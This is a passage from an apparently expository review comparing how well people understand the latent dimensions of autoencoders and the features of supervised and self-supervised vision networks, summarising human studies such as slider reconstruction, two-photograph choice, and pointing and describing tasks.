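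A researcher could also follow the fish study more closely by training a new classifier only on the SAE features that pass inspection. The ResNet result suggests that a classifier trained on all the SAE features, before any were discarded, would be only slightly less accurate than the original. However, the researcher would have to check thousands of features, and a feature that mixed the pin with the skin around it would pose the same problem as a mixed dimension in a GP-LVM. Once the biologist has learned of the pins from the SAE, it may be simpler to paint them over in all the photographs and retrain the CNN.

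## Which features do people understand better when tested?

In most studies, the researchers who trained or analysed a model also named its features. Some experiments have given features to outsiders and measured what they could do with them. Nobody appears to have tested the same people on both the dimensions of a VAE and the features of a CNN classifier trained on the same pictures. The existing tests compare either different latent-variable models or different networks without a decoder.

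### Rebuilding a picture with sliders

The slider test of Ross and colleagues works for any model with a decoder $g$. The computer displays two pictures, $x = g(z)$ and $x' = g(z')$, decoded from the codes $z$ and $z'$ of two images that the model was not trained on. The participant must move sliders, one for each dimension of the code, until $x$ is close enough to $x'$. A solution always exists because the same decoder produces both pictures.

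For handwritten digits, Ross and colleagues rounded every pixel to black or white and measured the distance as

$$d(x,x') = 1 - \frac{|S \cap S'|}{|S \cup S'|}$$

where $S$ and $S'$ are the sets of pixels that make up the two digits. If each digit covers 100 pixels and they share 80, the two together cover 120, so the agreement is 80/120, or 67%. The target was 75%. Participants who got stuck could skip a picture after 45 seconds, and the completion rate is the share of pictures they solved.

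The team began with two artificial datasets for which they knew the best possible code. One was dSprites, a set of computer-drawn shapes used in many disentanglement studies, and the other was a set of curves that add a sine wave to a straight line. Both have five true factors, such as size and rotation for the shapes, or slope and frequency for the curves. For each dataset, 15 people recruited online tried a plain autoencoder, a VAE and a model with one slider per true factor, and rated each model's difficulty from 1 to 7.

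| Data | Model | DCI disentanglement | Completed (%) | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes | Autoencoder | 0.14 | 15 | 6.9 |
| Shapes | VAE | 0.40 | 51 | 6.2 |
| Shapes | True factors | 1.00 | 75 | 4.2 |
| Curves | Autoencoder | 0.21 | 34 | 5.9 |
| Curves | VAE | 0.40 | 63 | 4.1 |
| Curves | True factors | 1.00 | 83 | 4.0 |

Participants did better with the more disentangled codes. This is some of the first evidence that disentanglement scores are related to what people can do with a code. Even with the true factors, participants failed on a quarter of the shapes, so a success rate well below 100% does not mean that a code is hard to understand.

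The team then repeated the test with handwritten digits, for which nobody knows the true factors. They recruited 15 new people for each of seven models, 105 in total, and gave each person seven pictures. The models included the β-TCVAE, which penalises dependence between dimensions, and a version of it that also received the digit labels. They also included InfoGAN, an unsupervised generator trained against a second network that learns to distinguish its pictures from real ones.

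| Model | Continuous dimensions | Completed (%) | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 5 | 38 | 5.6 |
| VAE | 5 | 40 | 5.9 |
| InfoGAN | 5 | 51 | 5.7 |
| β-TCVAE | 5 | 62 | 5.0 |
| β-TCVAE with labels | 5 | 73 | 3.4 |
| Autoencoder | 10 | 35 | 5.3 |
| β-TCVAE with labels | 10 | 71 | 4.4 |

The standard VAE was hardly better than the plain autoencoder, so a prior and a short code are not enough to make handwriting easy to control. The model that used labels did best. It had a separate control for the digit, so participants could choose a 7 and then adjust how it was written.

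The groups were small and completion rates varied widely from person to person, so each average has a standard error of about six to eight points. The 24-point lead of the β-TCVAE over the autoencoder is therefore probably real, but its size is uncertain. Ross and colleagues ran 435 statistical tests, so they set a strict significance threshold of $p < 0.00011$. Even the difference between the autoencoder and the model with labels ($p = 0.0006$) did not meet it.

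The figures for ten dimensions understate the gap between the two models because the team kept only people who had solved at least one picture. That was 42% of those who tried the autoencoder and 88% of those who tried the model with labels. If we count everyone else as having solved nothing, the two rates fall to about 15% and 62%.

A person can also solve the task without understanding the dimensions, by moving each slider for as long as the agreement percentage rises. This should work better with a model that can generate only a narrow range of images. The β-TCVAE may be such a model, because its reconstructions were less accurate than the autoencoder's (an error of 25.4 against 15.5), and this could explain part of its lead. Ross and colleagues reply that the model with labels had a lower error than the β-TCVAE and still did better. On the curves, the model with the true factors could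 reproduce every example exactly and had the highest completion rate. They concede that a narrow range may have helped in some cases.

### What people called the dimensions

The team asked ten students to think aloud while using three of the digit models, to find out whether people were understanding or just searching. The students could type a label beside each slider. Five of the students used models with five continuous dimensions.

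Students labeled four of the plain autoencoder's five dimensions, but each label came from only one student: "791", "thickness", "rotate" and "stretch". For the model with labels, the students largely agreed, calling one dimension "Rotation", "rotate", "ccw" (counterclockwise), "LR Skew" and "skew rotate cw/ccw". The β-TCVAE was in between. One student called one of its dimensions "thickness" and another called it "closedness", while two others wrote "0-1" and "2-0", which name the digits at the two ends of the slider rather than the property that changes.

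The students' behaviour matched their labels. With the autoencoder, they gave up on working out what the sliders meant and moved them until the percentage improved. One student found this less demanding because they could hold a conversation while doing it. With the model that used labels, the students could often tell in advance which slider to move and in which direction.

Students also reported understanding the model with labels better when it had fewer dimensions. On a scale from 1 to 5, students given five dimensions rated their understanding of them at 3.6 for the model with labels and 1.4 for the autoencoder. The other five students, who were given ten dimensions, rated their understanding at 2.4 for the model with labels. The fish classifiers used 14 dimensions, and a fish is harder to describe than a digit, but a biologist would have more than ten minutes to study the dimensions.

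Ross and colleagues did not test a classifier, because their task needs a decoder. They left it to future work to test networks that only turn images into features.

### Why guessing one dimension failed

The team compared the slider test with a more conventional one. Participants saw a picture and had to say whether a given dimension was low, medium or high. The screen also showed either example pictures for each level or strips of pictures in which only that dimension changed. Guessing would be right a third of the time.

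This test did not reliably separate good codes from bad ones. People were expected to do better with the true factors than with the autoencoder. When they used example pictures of the curves, however, they were right 65% of the time for the true factors and 81% for the autoencoder. For the shapes, they did do better with the true factors, at 75% compared with 61%.

The students explained that they matched the new picture to the most similar example without trying to work out what the dimension meant. The autoencoder's "high" and "low" examples of the curves sometimes varied so little that this was very easy. But some of the true factors made the question almost impossible. A rotation close to 0 degrees looks the same as one close to 360 degrees, yet the first counted as "low" and the second as "high". A change in the frequency of a wave is invisible if the wave is nearly flat.

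The layout of the strips also affected the answers. People could judge a shape's vertical position almost perfectly but struggled with its horizontal position, because the strip also ran horizontally. Researchers usually interpret latent dimensions from these displays, so a person may fail to recognise a simple dimension in a traversal, or may match pictures correctly without understanding it.

### Choosing between two photographs

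For networks without a decoder, the usual test has been a choice between two photographs. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, used it on InceptionV1, the CNN classifier with the cat-and-car unit. Participants saw pictures that activated a feature map very strongly or very weakly, then chose which of two new photographs would also activate it strongly. They were right 92% of the time when the examples were photographs and 82% when they were synthetic images generated to activate the map. With no examples, they were close to the 50% expected from guessing. Participants who knew about CNNs did no better than those who didn't.

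By this measure, people understand the features of a supervised CNN fairly well. But the team had made the task as easy as possible by taking the new photographs from the two extremes of the map's activation. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) repeated the test on nine networks, with at least 63 participants for each. When the examples were photographs, people were right about 80% of the time. There was no practically relevant difference between the networks, although their accuracy on ImageNet ranged from about 60% to 85%. Two of them were CNNs of the same design, one trained on ImageNet labels and the other on captioned pictures.

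When Zimmermann and colleagues used new photographs with slightly less extreme activations, around the 99th percentile, performance dropped sharply. People had learned to recognise what activates a unit most, but this told them little about how the unit responds to other pictures.

Scores also depend on how similar the wrong answer is to the right one. Laina, Fong and Vedaldi (2020), in *Quantifying Learnability and Describability of Visual Concepts Emerging in Representation Learning*, tested groups of photographs that self-supervised networks had put together. Participants saw examples from a group and chose which of two new photographs belonged to it. For the network MoCo, they were right 90% to 100% of the time when the wrong photograph came from anywhere else in the collection, but only 57% to 75% of the time when it came from the most similar group. A high score may therefore mean only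 that the wrong photograph was easy to rule out.

In *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (May 2026), Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues found another flaw in the test used by Zimmermann and colleagues. They repeated it with the same weakly activating examples but replaced the strongly activating ones with photographs from the middle of the ranking, which contain almost no information about the unit. If the test measured only whether people understood what activates a unit, participants should have been right half the time. They were right 60.0% of the time for the CNN ResNet-50 (62 participants) and 53.6% for a vision transformer (46 participants).

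People can choose the right photograph by elimination. If all the weakly activating examples contain corn, a new photograph with corn is probably the wrong answer, and people can reject it without knowing what the unit responds to. This shortcut helped more with the CNN, ResNet-50, than with the transformer, so the two networks' raw scores are not comparable. In the earlier study, ResNet-50 scored 83% and the transformer 80%. After subtracting each network's baseline, Colin and colleagues found that the transformer scored higher, with about 26 points to ResNet-50's 23.

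However, the reversal depends on how one makes the correction. ResNet-50 started from 60.0%, so it had less room for improvement. As a share of the possible improvement, ResNet-50 scores $23/40 = 57.5\%$ and the transformer $26.4/46.4 \approx 56.9\%$, so they are practically tied. The control therefore undermines the old ranking without supporting a new one.

### Pointing at a feature and describing it

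Colin and colleagues then designed two tests that people could not pass by ruling out a wrong answer, and analysed about 13,400 responses from 377 people. They tested six vision transformers, which are networks that cut a picture into patches and pass information between all of them. Two of these, ViT-B and the smaller ViT-S, were trained on class labels. DINOv2 and DINOv3 are self-supervised, and CLIP and SigLIP were trained to match pictures with captions. These four were about the size of ViT-B.

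The researchers used sparse autoencoders to split each network's activations into features. They took one photograph from each of 559 broad categories in ImageNet and chose the three features that mattered most for classifying it. This gave 545 to 1,305 different features per network. For each feature, participants saw an image generated to activate it, nine photographs that activated it strongly, and heatmaps showing where it responded in those photographs.

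In the pointing test, they clicked on the place in a new photograph where they expected the feature to respond. Let $p$ be the share of pixels in that photograph's heatmap with a value no higher than the clicked one, and $p_\mu$ the same share for the heatmap's average value. The score is

$$s = \begin{cases} 0.5\,\dfrac{p}{p_\mu} & \text{if } p < p_\mu \\[2ex] 0.5 + 0.5\,\dfrac{p-p_\mu}{1-p_\mu} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

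A click on a pixel of average value scores 0.5, and a click on the brightest pixel scores 1. If 70% of the pixels lie below the average ($p_\mu = 0.7$), a click at the 94th percentile scores $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.24/0.3 = 0.9$, and one at the 35th percentile scores 0.25.

In the describing test, participants wrote a short description of the feature and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The researchers scored the descriptions for plausibility and agreement. Plausibility is the CLIP similarity between a description and the parts of the nine photographs where the feature responded most. Descriptions paired with unrelated pictures score about 0.19. Agreement is the similarity between different people's descriptions of the same feature. The table gives the average confidence and the median scores, with the pointing score multiplied by 100.

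| Network | Learned from | Pointing | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | Class labels | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S | Class labels | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | Captions | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | Images only | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | Captions | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | Images only | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

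People understood the features of ViT-B significantly better than those of the four networks of the same size trained without class labels. This is the opposite of what we would expect if training on labels made features harder to interpret.

The supervised networks' lead is more certain than its size. The heatmaps are estimates, made by hiding parts of the picture and measuring how the feature's response changes. When the researchers scored the same clicks against heatmaps from another method, ViT-B was still first with 73.8, but DINOv3 (72.4) and CLIP (72.2) were close behind, and ViT-S fell below both to 69.2. The supervised networks also led in the describing test, which doesn't depend on a heatmap for a new photograph. With six other models in place of CLIP as the judge, ViT-B still had the most plausible descriptions among the five networks of equal size, and SigLIP the least.

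People's confidence was a poor guide to how well they understood the features. They felt most confident about DINOv2's features, but they were least accurate at pointing to those features and agreed least about what the features were. A researcher who looks through a set of features and feels that they make sense could be similarly mistaken.

### Local features

The best predictor of a network's scores was how local its features were, meaning how far they concentrate on a small part of the picture. Colin and colleagues measured this with the Hoyer index. For a heatmap with $n$ pixel values $h_i$, it is

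$$H = \frac{\sqrt{n} - \dfrac{\sum_i |h_i|}{\sqrt{\sum_i h_i^2}}}{\sqrt{n}-1}$$

On a heatmap of four pixels, $H$ is 0 for the values (1, 1, 1, 1), 0.59 for (1, 1, 0, 0) and 1 for (1, 0, 0, 0). Across the six networks, average $H$ had a rank correlation of 0.91 with pointing, 0.99 with plausibility and 0.82 with agreement. People have something definite to look at when a feature responds to one small area, but with a diffuse feature they have to guess what large parts of several photographs have in common.

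The scoring rule does not create this link, because it puts local features at a slight disadvantage. A random click is equally likely to land at any percentile, so its average score is $0.75 - 0.5\,p_\mu$. A feature with a few very bright pixels usually has a high $p_\mu$, because most pixels are below the average. At $p_\mu = 0.7$, random clicks average 0.40 instead of 0.5.

Zimmermann and colleagues had looked for a similar link and found no reliable one. They compared individual units by having people choose between two photographs, whereas the later study compared the averages of six networks. Locality may therefore help explain why one network is easier to understand than another, without predicting which features within a network are easier to understand. With only six networks, the link may also reflect some other difference between them. DINOv3 offers some support for the role of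 locality, since its training explicitly promotes local features and its pointing score was almost nine points higher than DINOv2's.

Locality could matter for latent dimensions too, though nobody has tested this. In the plant study, the GP-LVM dimensions that covered large areas of soil would probably score badly on pointing, while the autoencoder dimensions, which followed the leaves, might do better.

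A network's accuracy did not significantly predict how well people understood its features. The rank correlation between pointing scores and accuracy was −0.48 for ImageNet and −0.54 for labelling every pixel of a scene. The researchers concluded that people's understanding of features is largely independent of performance. But with six networks, a correlation has to exceed about 0.8 in magnitude to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate conflict between accuracy and interpretability.

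A network's agreement with people about broad similarities, such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider or like grass, also predicted the scores. Its correlation with pointing was 0.84 on one collection of human judgements and 0.71, which was not significant, on another. Agreement about fine differences, such as those between two species of butterfly, did not predict the scores. Biologists comparing populations of one species are interested in fine differences of this kind.

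### Transformers and ImageNet photographs

None of the six networks was a CNN, so the results don't directly apply to the VGG16 classifiers in the fish and plant studies. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) checked computed measures of interpretability against human judgements, then used them to rate many networks. Transformers and smaller, less accurate CNNs usually scored lower than larger, more accurate CNNs. A ranking of transformers may therefore not apply to CNNs.

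None of these networks was a latent-variable model, so the results do not show how a β-TCVAE would have scored. The networks trained without class labels did score lower, which counts against the general idea that avoiding such labels makes features easier to understand.

The choice of photographs may have favoured the supervised networks. The researchers used ImageNet to train the sparse autoencoders, find the example pictures, select the most important features and test the participants. A network that has learned ImageNet's classes probably has features that follow those classes, and a feature is easy to describe when its nine example photographs all show turtles. Networks trained on broader collections of pictures may have features that group pictures differently. Repeating the test with images from another source, such as a microscope, would show how much of the gap remains.

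The participants were also members of the public, so the test measured whether people can point to features and describe them, not whether a specialist can relate them to anatomy.

### Autoencoders, classifiers and human judgement

Some studies of human vision compare an autoencoder with a supervised CNN on the same pictures. They measure whether a model's features contain the information people use to judge a picture, not whether people understand those features.

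In *Unsupervised learning predicts human perception and misperception of gloss*, Storrs, Anderson and Fleming (2021) generated 10,000 pictures of bumpy surfaces, some glossy and some matte. They trained ten VAEs on the pictures without labels, and trained ten supervised CNNs to tell glossy from matte. Both kinds of network had a layer of ten numbers, from which a linear classifier could tell glossy from matte with more than 99% accuracy. Twenty people then rated the gloss of 50 new surfaces, most of which were between matte and mirror-like. Predictions from the ten-number layer explained 84% of the variation in the ratings for the VAEs and 40% for the CNNs.

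The supervised networks did worse here because they were trained only to separate two classes, which did not require them to arrange the surfaces in between. The VAE succeeded, but its code was still hard to interpret. The whole code predicted gloss and lighting much better than any single dimension did, so a person inspecting the ten dimensions one at a time would not have found one that simply represented gloss.

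Daube, Xu and colleagues (2021) made a more tightly controlled comparison in *Grounding deep neural network predictions of human categorization behavior*. They trained five networks with the same type of convolutional encoder on about three million computer-generated faces. Two were classifiers, one learned to place pictures of the same person close together, and two were autoencoders. Fourteen people rated how much random faces resembled four of their colleagues, and the researchers predicted each person's ratings from each network's features.

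The autoencoders gave the best predictions, because their codes captured the three-dimensional shape of the face most accurately. The best of them was trained to produce a frontal view of every face, whatever the angle in the picture. This training involved some human guidance, because each picture had to be matched to the correct frontal view. Principal components of the raw pixels predicted the ratings almost as well as the autoencoders, but did much worse in a later test with faces turned to the side. Daube and colleagues suggest that rebuilding a face requires information about the whole face, whereas a classifier can identify people from a few isolated features.

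Soulos and Isik (2024) came closest to the missing experiment in *Disentangled deep generative models reveal coding principles of the human face processing network*. They trained a FactorVAE with 24 dimensions on photographs of celebrities and inspected the traversals. They agreed on names for 16 dimensions, such as "smile", "hairline" and "skin tone", and considered the other eight uninterpretable. In a standard VAE, each traversal changed several things at once. But the raters were the two researchers themselves, and one of the 16 names, "Lighting / Face width", covers two unrelated properties.

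The researchers also reduced VGG-Face, a supervised CNN for faces, to 24 dimensions for a fair comparison. They used it only to predict brain activity, which the FactorVAE predicted at least as well, and did not try to name VGG-Face's dimensions. Outside raters could have named the dimensions of both models by comparing photographs from the two ends of each dimension, without using the FactorVAE's decoder. That would have measured how well people understand each model's features. Repeating the test with traversals for the FactorVAE would have shown how much the decoder helps.
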